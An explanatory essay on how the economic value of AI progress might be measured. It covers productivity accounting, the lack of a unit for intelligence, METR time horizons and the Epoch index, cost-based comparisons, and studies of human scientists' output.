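# Measuring the returns to intelligence: what time to discovery and other proxies capture of the value of AI progress

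## What returns to intelligence are, and how labour and capital are measured

The returns to intelligence are the extra amount of some outcome (cures, theorems, working software) that people get when they apply more intelligence and keep every other input the same. The idea comes from economics, where the return to labour is what one more worker adds to output. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed applying it to artificial intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wanted people to ask how much being smarter helps with each task, and how soon.

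Knowing the returns to intelligence would help anyone deciding where AI is worth its cost, but they cannot be measured directly. Estimating them requires a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that cannot be measured. One candidate is time to discovery, the time from the start of a search, or from the posing of a problem, to the result. If AI brings a cure forward by ten years, those ten years seem like a fair measure of what the AI was worth. Economists have been measuring labour and capital for decades, and their methods and difficulties can help us judge whether time to discovery is a good proxy.

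### Planes and pilots

Economists call the inputs to production "factors". The usual ones are labour, land and capital. Capital means machines, buildings, software and other lasting things that help to make goods. The marginal return to a factor is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other factors stay fixed.

Amodei's illustration is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. In a made-up example, the air force has 10 planes, each plane can fly two missions a day, and each pilot can fly one. With 12 pilots it flies 12 missions a day, and a thirteenth pilot adds one more. With 20 pilots the planes are flying all the missions they can, so a twenty-first pilot adds nothing. An eleventh plane would add nothing with 12 pilots, but it would add two missions a day with 30.

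A production function is a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Here it is the number of pilots or twice the number of planes, whichever is smaller. Elasticity expresses the same returns as the percentage change in output when an input rises by one percent. The elasticity of missions with respect to pilots is 1 while planes stand idle and 0 once none do.

Most production is less rigid than this. A common textbook formula is Q = K^0.25 × L^0.75, where Q is output, K capital and L labour. The exponents are the elasticities, so one percent more labour gives about 0.75 percent more output. Doubling labour with the same capital raises output by 68 percent, after which an extra worker adds about 16 percent less than one did before the doubling. In both cases, the return to labour depends on how much labour there already is and on how much there is of everything else, and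 the same will hold for intelligence.

### How statisticians count labour and capital

The pilots and planes were already counted, but in a real economy statisticians have to combine surgeons and cleaners into a measure of labour, and lathes and warehouses into a measure of capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes how it does this in the *Office of Productivity and Technology* chapter of its handbook. It starts from the production function Q = A × f(K, L), where Q is output, K is capital and L is labour. A stands for the state of technology and multiplies whatever labour and capital produce.

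The BLS first measures labour in hours, including coffee breaks and time when the machines are down but excluding paid holidays. Because an hour of surgery and an hour of sweeping differ in value, its statisticians group the hours by workers' age, education and sex, and weight each group by its median wage, BLS technical notes explain. In effect, an hour from a group that earns twice as much counts as twice as much labour. This method assumes perfectly competitive markets, where employers pay each input the value of what it adds at the margin. The wage is therefore a proxy for the value of the work, and the statisticians don't test workers' skill directly.

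Capital is harder to measure because a firm typically buys a machine once, uses it for years and rents it to no one, so a year of its services has no market price. The BLS therefore adds up past investment, adjusted for price changes, and subtracts an allowance for wear and obsolescence. It then estimates the rent that the firm is in effect paying itself. In the simplest version, this rent is the machine's price times the sum of its depreciation rate and the rate of return the money could have earned elsewhere. A $100,000 machine that loses a tenth of its value each year, when money could earn 5 percent elsewhere, costs $15,000 a year to use.

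With labour and capital in hand, BLS statisticians can ask how much of the growth in output the two inputs explain:

growth in A = growth in Q − (capital's share × growth in K) − (labour's share × growth in L)

The shares are the fractions of income that go to each input, and if markets are competitive, they equal the elasticities. The remaining term on the left is the growth of total factor productivity, or TFP. BLS's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) gives the figures for American private business outside farming. Output grew by 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital input grew by 2.7 percent and labour input by 1.1 percent, of which 0.4 percentage points came from more hours and 0.6 from a more skilled mix of workers. Weighted by their shares, the inputs together grew by 1.7 percent, and TFP grew by the remaining 0.8 percent. Some of these figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

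Part of that 0.8 percent is technical progress, but it also includes better management, economies of scale and every error in the other figures, which is why Charles Hulten's *Total Factor Productivity* (2000) describes the residual as a measure of ignorance. The residual would also miss some of the effects of AI, because research and software count as capital. In BLS figures for 2024, intellectual property of this kind accounts for more than half of that year's growth in capital input. If AI made American scientists more effective in 2025, part of the effect may appear in the residual, part in capital and part in the scientists' wages, and the accounts offer no way to combine the parts.

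### The quarrel over capital

Capital has no natural unit either, and economists argued over this for twenty years. In 1953 Joan Robinson, of Cambridge in England, complained that students learned to write K in their production functions without asking what units it was measured in. *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) retells the dispute that followed with economists around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Looms and lorries can be added together only by their value in money. That value depends on the rate of interest, because capital takes time to build and pays off over time. But the simple theory used the quantity of capital to explain the rate of interest, so it was circular. Paul Samuelson, of MIT, gave an example with two ways of making champagne. The first takes 7 units of labour two periods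 before the sale. The second takes 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. With no interest the first is cheaper, at 7 against 8. At 75 percent interest per period the second is slightly cheaper, and at 150 percent the first is cheaper again. Neither method simply uses more capital, so a fall in the interest rate need not push producers towards more of it. By 1966 Samuelson had conceded that the simple theory could not hold in general.

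Economists kept using K. In *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, Baqaee and Farhi (2018) judge that the English side won the argument but arguably failed to change practice, because it had no workable alternative and the flawed model needed very little data. They propose using as many separate factors as the economy requires instead of combining all capital into one number. So the lack of a natural unit does not by itself rule out measuring the returns to intelligence, but it does mean that a single figure for intelligence could work tolerably for some purposes and mislead badly for others, as the single figure for capital did.

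### Amodei's proposal

Amodei thought two predictions about very capable AI were wrong. One was that it would transform the world within days, as intelligence built on itself. The other was that data and social obstacles limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add little. He expected the benefit of greater intelligence to vary by task, and suggested looking for whatever runs short when intelligence is plentiful, as planes run short when there are too many pilots. He listed five such limiting factors. By intelligence he meant a general ability to solve problems across many fields, and he set aside the debate over whether it is one thing.

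- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. A large project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
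- Constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy for every bit erased.

These limits are tighter in the short run than in the long run. An air force has a fixed number of planes this month, but clever people can build more over several years. Similarly, intelligence might produce a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals, speed up construction of a larger particle accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials. Amodei describes intelligence as heavily constrained at first, then gradually overcoming every constraint except physical laws. Any figure for the returns to intelligence therefore needs a time period, because the return in a field could be close to nothing over one year and very large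 over fifteen.

Amodei guessed that the limits still allow a great deal of progress, including decades of biological progress in a few years. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, agreed with much of the essay but thought that human failings, institutions and laws would slow progress more than Amodei expected. Both used the same framework but assumed different numbers, which neither had measured.

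All five of Amodei's factors lie outside intelligence, but intelligence itself may also have an upper bound. Noahpinion, the newsletter of the economist Noah Smith, quotes a conjecture to this effect by the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder: once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further polishing hardly matters. If he is right, returns would fall even with unlimited data and instant experiments. Results would level off in much the same way under either explanation, but building more laboratories would help only if a shortage of laboratories were the cause.

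### What is different about intelligence

Amodei thought the closest existing economics was the work on general purpose technologies, such as electricity, and on the intangible investments firms need to use them. But intelligence differs from labour and capital in ways that affect measurement.

Intelligence always comes in a person or machine that has other qualities too. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, but it also runs as millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Suppose a laboratory adopts such a system and its output triples. Some of the gain comes from smarter work. The rest comes from having far more workers, who also work around the clock, and that is a return to labour in the ordinary sense. Statisticians deliberately combine the two when they weight hours by wages, so that one hour at double pay counts as two hours at single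 pay. That may be acceptable for bricklaying, but it is much less so for mathematics, because even a large number of people who cannot follow a proof cannot replace one person who can find it.

National accounts classify the same ability differently depending on whether a person or a program supplies it. In *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts advises statisticians to treat AI as a kind of software, which makes it capital, whereas a person's skills do not count as an asset. When a radiologist reads a scan, the accounts record the work as labour. If the hospital owns a program that reads the scan, the work is a service of capital, and if the hospital pays for the program by the month without a long contract, it is a purchased service. The OECD notes that there is still no standard definition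 of investment in AI as a separate asset.

No one sells intelligence on its own. In the working group's example, a farmer who buys a self-driving tractor pays one price for the tractor and the AI in it. A salary likewise pays for experience and reliability as well as intelligence. The closest thing to a market for intelligence alone is the one in which firms pay AI developers for access to their models, but even those prices reflect something else as well. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-source models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same measured intelligence. A gap that large would be unlikely to last if buyers were paying only for measured intelligence. Statisticians' method of inferring quality from pay, already unreliable for surgeons, is therefore even less reliable for intelligence.

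The last difference, which may be the most troublesome, is that a marginal return compares more input with less input on the same task, but smarter people and systems often choose a different task. For example, a biologist might see how to answer a question using cells in a dish instead of an animal experiment. A measurement of how much faster AI makes animal experiments would miss that gain entirely. Labour and capital can also change what people attempt, but choosing what to attempt is a large part of what intelligence is used for.

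### From intelligence to value

A full measurement has to cover, in order, the intelligence that goes in, the progress that results, the time gained, and the value of that time. In an invented example, a treatment normally takes 12 years to develop, 4 to find the compound and 8 for trials, and a better AI model halves the search time.

The first link is how much more intelligence the better model supplied, which has no agreed unit. The second is progress. The search went twice as fast, but the trials took as long as before, so the whole project shrank by only a sixth, from 12 years to 10. The time gained is the counterfactual date (when the discovery would have come without this AI) minus the actual date, and it may be less than two years. If a rival laboratory would have had the treatment ready in year 11, the world gained only one year. The value of that year depends on how many patients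 were waiting and how ill they were.

Some economists value progress directly, without considering when discoveries happen. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), which takes up Amodei's phrase in a formal model, sets a price on progress, such as a price for each year of healthy life, and calculates a rate of return on research spending. That works when progress comes in small steps that can be priced. But the date matters a great deal for a single discovery that someone else would have made later. If the rival laboratory had been one week behind, the same model, with the same doubling of search speed, would have gained the patients a week.

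## Whether intelligence has a unit

A return is the ratio of extra output to extra input. An air force, for example, can count both its missions (the output) and its pilots (the input). For the returns to intelligence, the input is extra intelligence, so stating the return requires saying how much intelligence was added.

Temperature illustrates what a unit of measurement requires. Someone who can only feel that a bath is hotter than a pond, and the pond hotter than snow, has an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them. Celsius is an interval scale, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. But its zero is just the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so 200 kelvin is twice as hot as 100.

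A marginal return needs at least an interval scale, because otherwise "one more unit" has no fixed size. An elasticity needs a ratio scale, because percentage changes are meaningless without a true zero. An ordinal scale would show only that the better model achieved more. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good "y-axis", and that existing measures put models in roughly the right order but can't show how much better one is than another.

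### Scores, ratings and an index

Researchers usually measure intelligence with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that they give to many models and score as a percentage. As a measure of ability, the score is ordinal, meaning that it can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Although the percentage has a true zero, a model that scores zero may still be able to do easier things, and one that scores 100 may have a lot left to learn. Similarly, a pupil who gets six sums right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50 percent better.

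Elo ratings, which chess players use, look more promising. A player with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning. The ratings are based on a model in which every player has a strength, γ, and player i beats player j with probability γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that Elo is this strength on a logarithmic scale. Strength has a true zero, which is the strength of a player who always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent. Researchers can rate chatbots in the same way by asking users which of two answers they prefer.

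Elo yields a ratio scale for the odds of winning. A model that beats a rival on 999 out of 1,000 programming problems may be only slightly better at programming, but very consistent, so the 999-to-1 odds don't mean it is 999 times better. In chess, a program with a thousand times the strength adds nothing for the purpose of beating a world champion, because any cheap smartphone can already do that.

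The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. It rests on this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch's researchers find the values of C, D and α that best fit a large table of scores. Psychologists call this technique item-response theory and use it to mark exams.

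The scale's zero is arbitrary. Epoch once put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and later, after changing the scale, at 150. This is harmless by itself, since Celsius has an arbitrary zero too. The intervals are a bigger problem, because they depend on the curve chosen to relate a model's ability to its benchmark score. With α set to 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27 percent, a model level with it scores 50, and a model two units above scores 88. On this curve, going from 88 to 99 percent takes 2.6 times as many units as going from 27 to 50. Statisticians also use another S-shaped curve, 1 − e^(−e^x), on which the two gains take about the same number of units. The choice of curve therefore determines whether the last few points seem to take more intelligence than the middle ones.

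Lewis grants that using a different curve would barely change the index's overall trend, and worries more about the benchmarks. Their designers choose new tests that separate the models available at the time. If newer tests separate models more sharply, or favour the kind of reasoning that newer models are good at, steady progress can look like acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three metrics, but cautions that all three emphasise programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

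People already draw conclusions about AI progress that are valid only if a capability index has equal intervals. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The arithmetic is sound, but it shows that capability grew about twice as fast only if a point near the top of the index represents the same gain in capability as a point further down.

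### Hours as a unit

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which it states in hours of human work. Hours are a familiar unit with a true zero. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. METR assembled 228 software tasks and timed engineers on them, usually with about four attempts per task. It averaged the successful times, but for the 29 percent of tasks with too few successes, it used an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then tried every task several times, and METR fitted a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls as the human time increases. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, it is about 4 minutes.

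Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the leading models' horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and that the update finds some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

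On a chart, the time horizon shoots upwards while the Epoch index climbs in something close to a straight line. Lewis shows that the two charts are essentially the same picture with a different y-axis. METR's curve is

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

where h is the model's horizon and t is the human time for the task. This is Epoch's equation with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. A quantity that rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale rises exponentially on an ordinary one.

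Measuring a model's time horizon in doublings rather than hours can change a finding about returns. Suppose three models with horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours find 10, 20 and 30 software bugs a week. Each doubling of the horizon adds 10 bugs, so returns per doubling are constant. But the first doubling adds 10 bugs per extra hour of horizon and the second adds only 5, so returns per hour are falling.

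Measuring capability in plain hours gives odd results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Lewis notes that if hours measure capability, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. The upgrade was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 6 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which seems a more sensible way to measure it.

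Doublings of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily after that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

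Duration may not measure difficulty at all. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a sceptical essay from 2025, compares Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, with Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. It makes little sense to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard. The time a single task takes also depends on who does it. METR's engineers were roughly ten times faster than its hired testers at tasks from METR's own code.

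A defender of the time horizon can answer that a measure doesn't need a theory behind it if the trend holds up, and the trend does hold up fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the human times were treated and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were much less robust. Every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the testers were systematically faster or slower than typical engineers by as much as individuals differ from one another.

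A time horizon measured on one kind of work also doesn't carry over to others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours at most, although Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like these as evidence that results on tidy test tasks overstate what AI can do on messy ones. On this evidence, a model has a different time horizon for each kind of work, and METR's figure applies to software tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check.

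### Why the measurement is getting harder

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. These were already running short in January 2026, when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) added that none of the tasks took longer than 30 hours and that the confidence intervals often spanned a factor of two in each direction. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and could double the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five.

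Longer tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars.

Much valuable work also has no answer that a computer can check. In METR's November update, as Newsroom America describes it, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these depend on human judges, who are slow and may disagree, so METR can't run thousands of them to draw a smooth curve.

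### Computing power

Measuring computing power avoids most of these problems. Engineers can count the arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model, and customers pay by the token, the fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Both counts are on ratio scales, and neither requires human testers.

Tokens and operations measure what goes into producing intelligence, much as hours measure what goes into labour. A token from a weak model counts the same as one from a strong model, just as an hour of sweeping counts the same as an hour of surgery until statisticians weight it by pay. Extra operations also add less and less capability. Fogelson and colleagues calculate, from a standard formula for how models improve with training, that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. Algorithms improve every year, so the same number of operations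 produces more capability now than it did in 2023. Faster chips can halve the waiting time for an answer without making the answer any better. Dividing results by operations gives a valid measure of the return to computing power, which is a different quantity from the return to intelligence.

### Usefulness and the score

Even a perfect scale of ability would not measure usefulness, which can rise faster or more slowly than ability. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure AI agents, METR notes that raising reliability from 95 to 100 percent can be far more valuable than raising it from 40 to 45. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions. Whether the model is 40, 45 or 95 percent reliable, a pharmacist has to recheck everything, because nobody knows which results are wrong. At 100 percent, the pharmacist can stop rechecking.

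For work like this, METR suggests counting the "number of nines", −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A 90 percent chance counts as 1, 99 percent as 2 and 99.9 percent as 3. Going from 95 to 99.5 percent adds 1, while going from 40 to 45 percent adds about 0.04.

By contrast, when a mathematician can check proofs by computer and try as often as needed, raising the success rate per attempt from 0 to 5 percent matters most. A hundred independent attempts at 5 percent each give a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success, and further improvement only reduces the number of attempts needed.

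Fogelson and colleagues show how the same facts can support two such views. If a task has many steps and a mistake at any step ruins it, a model with a 1 percent chance of error per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. Halving the error rate raises that to 138 steps. An engineer who checks the code after every step sees accuracy rise from 99 to 99.5 percent, while one who hands over whole projects sees the possible length double. They then extended the trends in METR's data to compare the most expensive models with cheaper ones that improve more slowly. In these projections, the cheaper models eventually catch up in success rate on tasks of a fixed length but fall further behind in time horizon. Whether extra investment in AI buys a lasting advantage therefore depends on whether the customer checks each step or hands over whole projects.

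### Measuring against money

One alternative to a unit of intelligence is to measure results as a function of money spent. METR's July review builds on two curves, one showing the score an AI agent reaches on a task for each amount spent and the other showing the same for a person. The amount should include all spending, such as running experiments as well as wages or the price of the model.

The figures below are invented. The task is to make a program run faster, and the score is the percentage gain in speed.

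| Money spent | Gain by the AI agent | Gain by a person |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| $1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| $2,000 | 11% | 10% |
| $10,000 | 12% | 30% |

They follow a pattern that METR thinks holds for most tasks today, in which agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. The table directly shows three of METR's metrics.

- Score at fixed cost. For $1,000 the agent gains 10 percent and the person 5. Most benchmark results take this form. It works well if the agent's curve soon levels off, but if more money keeps buying better results, the comparison depends on the budget that the tester happened to pick.
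- Cost at fixed score. A 10 percent gain costs $1,000 with the agent. Economists use this metric to track the falling prices of models. It gives no answer for a 30 percent gain, which this agent doesn't reach at any budget in the table.
- Cost relative to a human. This is the person's cost for a given score divided by the agent's. For a 5 percent gain it is $1,000 over $100, so the agent is 10 times cheaper, and for a 10 percent gain it is only 2 times cheaper. A single figure would be enough only if one curve were a copy of the other with every cost multiplied by the same number.

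The slope of a curve is a return to spending. In the table, increasing the budget tenfold, from $100 to $1,000, doubles the agent's result. A laboratory can also run two models on the same task with the same budget, and the difference in their results is what the better model added. This comparison is close to what Amodei asked for, and it needs only an ordinal scale of intelligence, which ranks one model above the other. It gives a return per upgrade for one task and one budget. It can't show whether the next upgrade will add as much, because there is no unit for the size of an upgrade.

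Using money as the unit also mixes intelligence with other factors, as wages and salaries do. If a provider halves its price, the agent's whole curve shifts towards lower costs although the model is no smarter. A budget of $1,000 might buy one careful attempt by a strong model or a hundred quick ones by a weak model. This mixture is not a problem for someone deciding what to buy.

The comparison with people starts to fail once an agent does better than a person at every budget. METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the two make equal progress, then has no finite value because their progress curves never cross. Their costs can still be compared. If a person needs $2,000 for a result and an agent needs $20, the agent is 100 times cheaper. But this requires a result that people can reach. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem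 open since 1946. OpenAI could plot the model's chance of solving it against the computing power used, but nobody knows what the disproof would have cost with people alone.

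## What the records of human researchers show

Researchers have no unit of intelligence, but they can test people's ability, follow them for decades and compare what they produce. The studies that come closest to measuring the return to ability in discovery use a school mathematics competition and the damage that the Nazis and the Second World War did to German science.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

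The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school pupils. Each country sends up to six, who attempt six problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked up the later doctorates, publications, citations and prizes of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. They adjusted for competition year and country.

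Each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical publications and 4.3 percent more citations. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread around the average, was 11 points. A difference of that size compounds to about a third more publications and 60 percent more citations.

Differences were larger for rarer achievements. Participants who scored eleven points higher were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which only about 1 percent of all participants did. Olympiad gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments. That factor is imprecise because only about ten of the 4,710 participants won the medal.

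High scorers published more partly because more of them became mathematicians. Only 22 percent of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and each extra point raised the chance of earning one by one percentage point. The Fields Medal comparison avoids this problem because everyone in it has a doctorate. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones, so Olympiad points, like benchmark scores, do not represent equal steps in ability.

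A high score might itself also help a career, by building confidence or making it easier to get into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge in their appendix that they cannot test this directly.

The return to ability also depends on what else is available, as with Amodei's pilots and planes. Participants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. If participants from poorer countries had matched those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced about 10 percent more publications. Weaker universities and the need to earn money may explain the gap, though some participants from poorer countries may have been less interested in mathematics as a career.

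### Scientists and buildings

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, directly compared the value of people and physical capital. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Neither the government nor the bombers chose departments by their scientific prospects, so Waldinger could use the losses as natural experiments.

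When a department lost 10 percent of its human capital, meaning its people and their skills, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital, meaning buildings and equipment, reduced short-run output a quarter as much, by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

This result doesn't isolate the return to intelligence, because a university that dismissed a professor also lost years of training, labor and a network of collaborators. It also doesn't show whether a university should spend its next million on people or buildings, because a tenth of its staff may cost far more than a tenth of its buildings, or the reverse.

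More recent evidence gives equipment a larger role. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and lasting fall in output. A university can rebuild a lecture hall, but it may struggle to replace an instrument that took ten years to perfect. The two studies are compatible if the lasting damage depends mainly on how hard the lost person or machine is to replace.

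### What employers pay for skill

The return to ability looks much smaller when measured by wages. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2014), in *Returns to Skills around the World*, used a survey that tested adults in 23 countries and recorded their pay. Mid-career workers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned 18 percent more on average. The difference was 28 percent in the United States and between 12 and 15 percent in the Nordic countries. Because the tests measure skill imperfectly, the true return is probably higher.

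Later data give lower figures, partly because the method differs. Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz analysed the 2022–2023 round of the survey for the OECD and found that wages were 11 percent higher per standard deviation of skill among people with the same amount of education. The figure was 7 percent within the same occupation, so much of the difference in pay comes from more skilled people working in better-paid occupations. These associations don't prove that skill caused the higher pay.

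A standard deviation among Olympiad participants, 11 points, probably covers only a small part of the differences in ability among all adults, because the participants come from the top end of the range. Even so, it was associated with 60 percent more citations, while a standard deviation among all adults was associated with 18 percent more pay.

One reason for the difference is that most jobs depend less on mathematical ability than mathematics does. Another is that wages include only what the worker captures. A mathematician who proves a useful theorem gets a salary, but anyone can use the theorem for free, so the social return (the gain to everyone) can be much larger than the private one. Wages also depend on bargaining and law. Hanushek and colleagues found lower returns to skill in countries with higher union membership and stricter job protection, although an hour of calculation may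 be just as useful there.

### Amodei's three tests

Amodei argued from the history of biology that the returns to intelligence in discovery are high. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thought such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented and creative researchers. He looked for three signs of high returns: the same few people made the discoveries, they could have made the discoveries years earlier, and the projects were cheap.

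Repeated success is evidence against pure luck. Suppose 100 major discoveries are spread at random among 10,000 equally able biologists. The discoveries form 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a discoverer, so even one repeat would be somewhat unusual. If the same people keep making discoveries, something must distinguish them from the rest.

That something could be reputation or money. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt found in 2018 that scientists who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost. The two groups are unlikely to have differed much in ability. Citations can also lead to more citations. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, a 2021 critique of the idea that lasting success reveals talent, reports evidence that scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations from other papers' reference lists.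 But it also reports that a model of purely random copying does not fit the record of scientific careers.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to separate lasting advantages from temporary ones. They studied programmers who publish packages of code for others to build on, and counted how many other packages came to depend on each person's work. Their main analysis covered 14,091 careers. For works k places apart in the same career, they calculated r(k), the correlation between how successful the two works were, and fitted the equation

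r(k) = A + Bρ^k

Because ρ is less than 1, the second term shrinks as the works get further apart. It represents momentum, where one success helps the next for a while. A stays the same at any distance and represents a lasting personal advantage. In the main estimate, A accounted for only about a fifth of the persistence in success.

That fifth includes the effects of visibility and position as well as ability. But the estimate may be too low, because Ibrahim and Zaki kept works that attracted no users in the data, and these were the majority. Software packages are very different from major discoveries in biology, but the result shows that a permanent quality of the person may explain little of a run of successes. The Olympiad study is better evidence for ability, because the pupils sat the test before they had a scientific reputation.

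To show that discoveries come late, Amodei used CRISPR, an immune system in bacteria that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, he wrote, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way. The review *CRISPR-Cas gene editing technology and its application prospect in medicinal plants* gives the main dates:

- In 1987 a Japanese group found strange repeated sequences in the DNA of a bacterium.
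- In 2005 researchers noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses.
- In 2007 an experiment showed that changing these sequences changed a bacterium's immunity to a virus.
- In 2012 researchers showed that they could direct the system to a chosen piece of DNA, and proposed using it to edit genes.

Eighteen of the 25 years had passed before anyone reported the match with viruses. For part of that time the necessary data did not exist. *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants*, another review, attributes the long mystery to a lack of DNA sequences to compare with the stretches between the repeats. Even a brilliant biologist in 1990 would have had little to search. Another seven years passed after 2005, some of them spent on necessary experiments. A better thinker might have saved several years, but insight alone would not have saved all 25. Amodei could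 reply that a better thinker would have seen which viruses to sequence and collected the data sooner, though the dates don't show how much sooner.

He also cited mRNA vaccines, whose inventors struggled for years to win support. Smarter inventors might not have helped, because the obstacle was other people's judgment. The case suggests high returns to better funding decisions, which are a different use of intelligence from invention.

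The history of CRISPR also complicates the idea that a few people make discovery after discovery. The geneticist Eric Lander, in an account of the field excerpted by WBUR (2016), pointed out that many of the main contributors did their important work near the start of their careers, several before the age of 30. They weren't repeat discoverers, and they can't have owed much to an established reputation. MIT Technology Review's *A Scientist's Contested History of CRISPR* (2016) reports that Lander's institute was then in a patent dispute over CRISPR and that critics accused him of playing down a rival's role, but neither dispute affects the contributors' ages.

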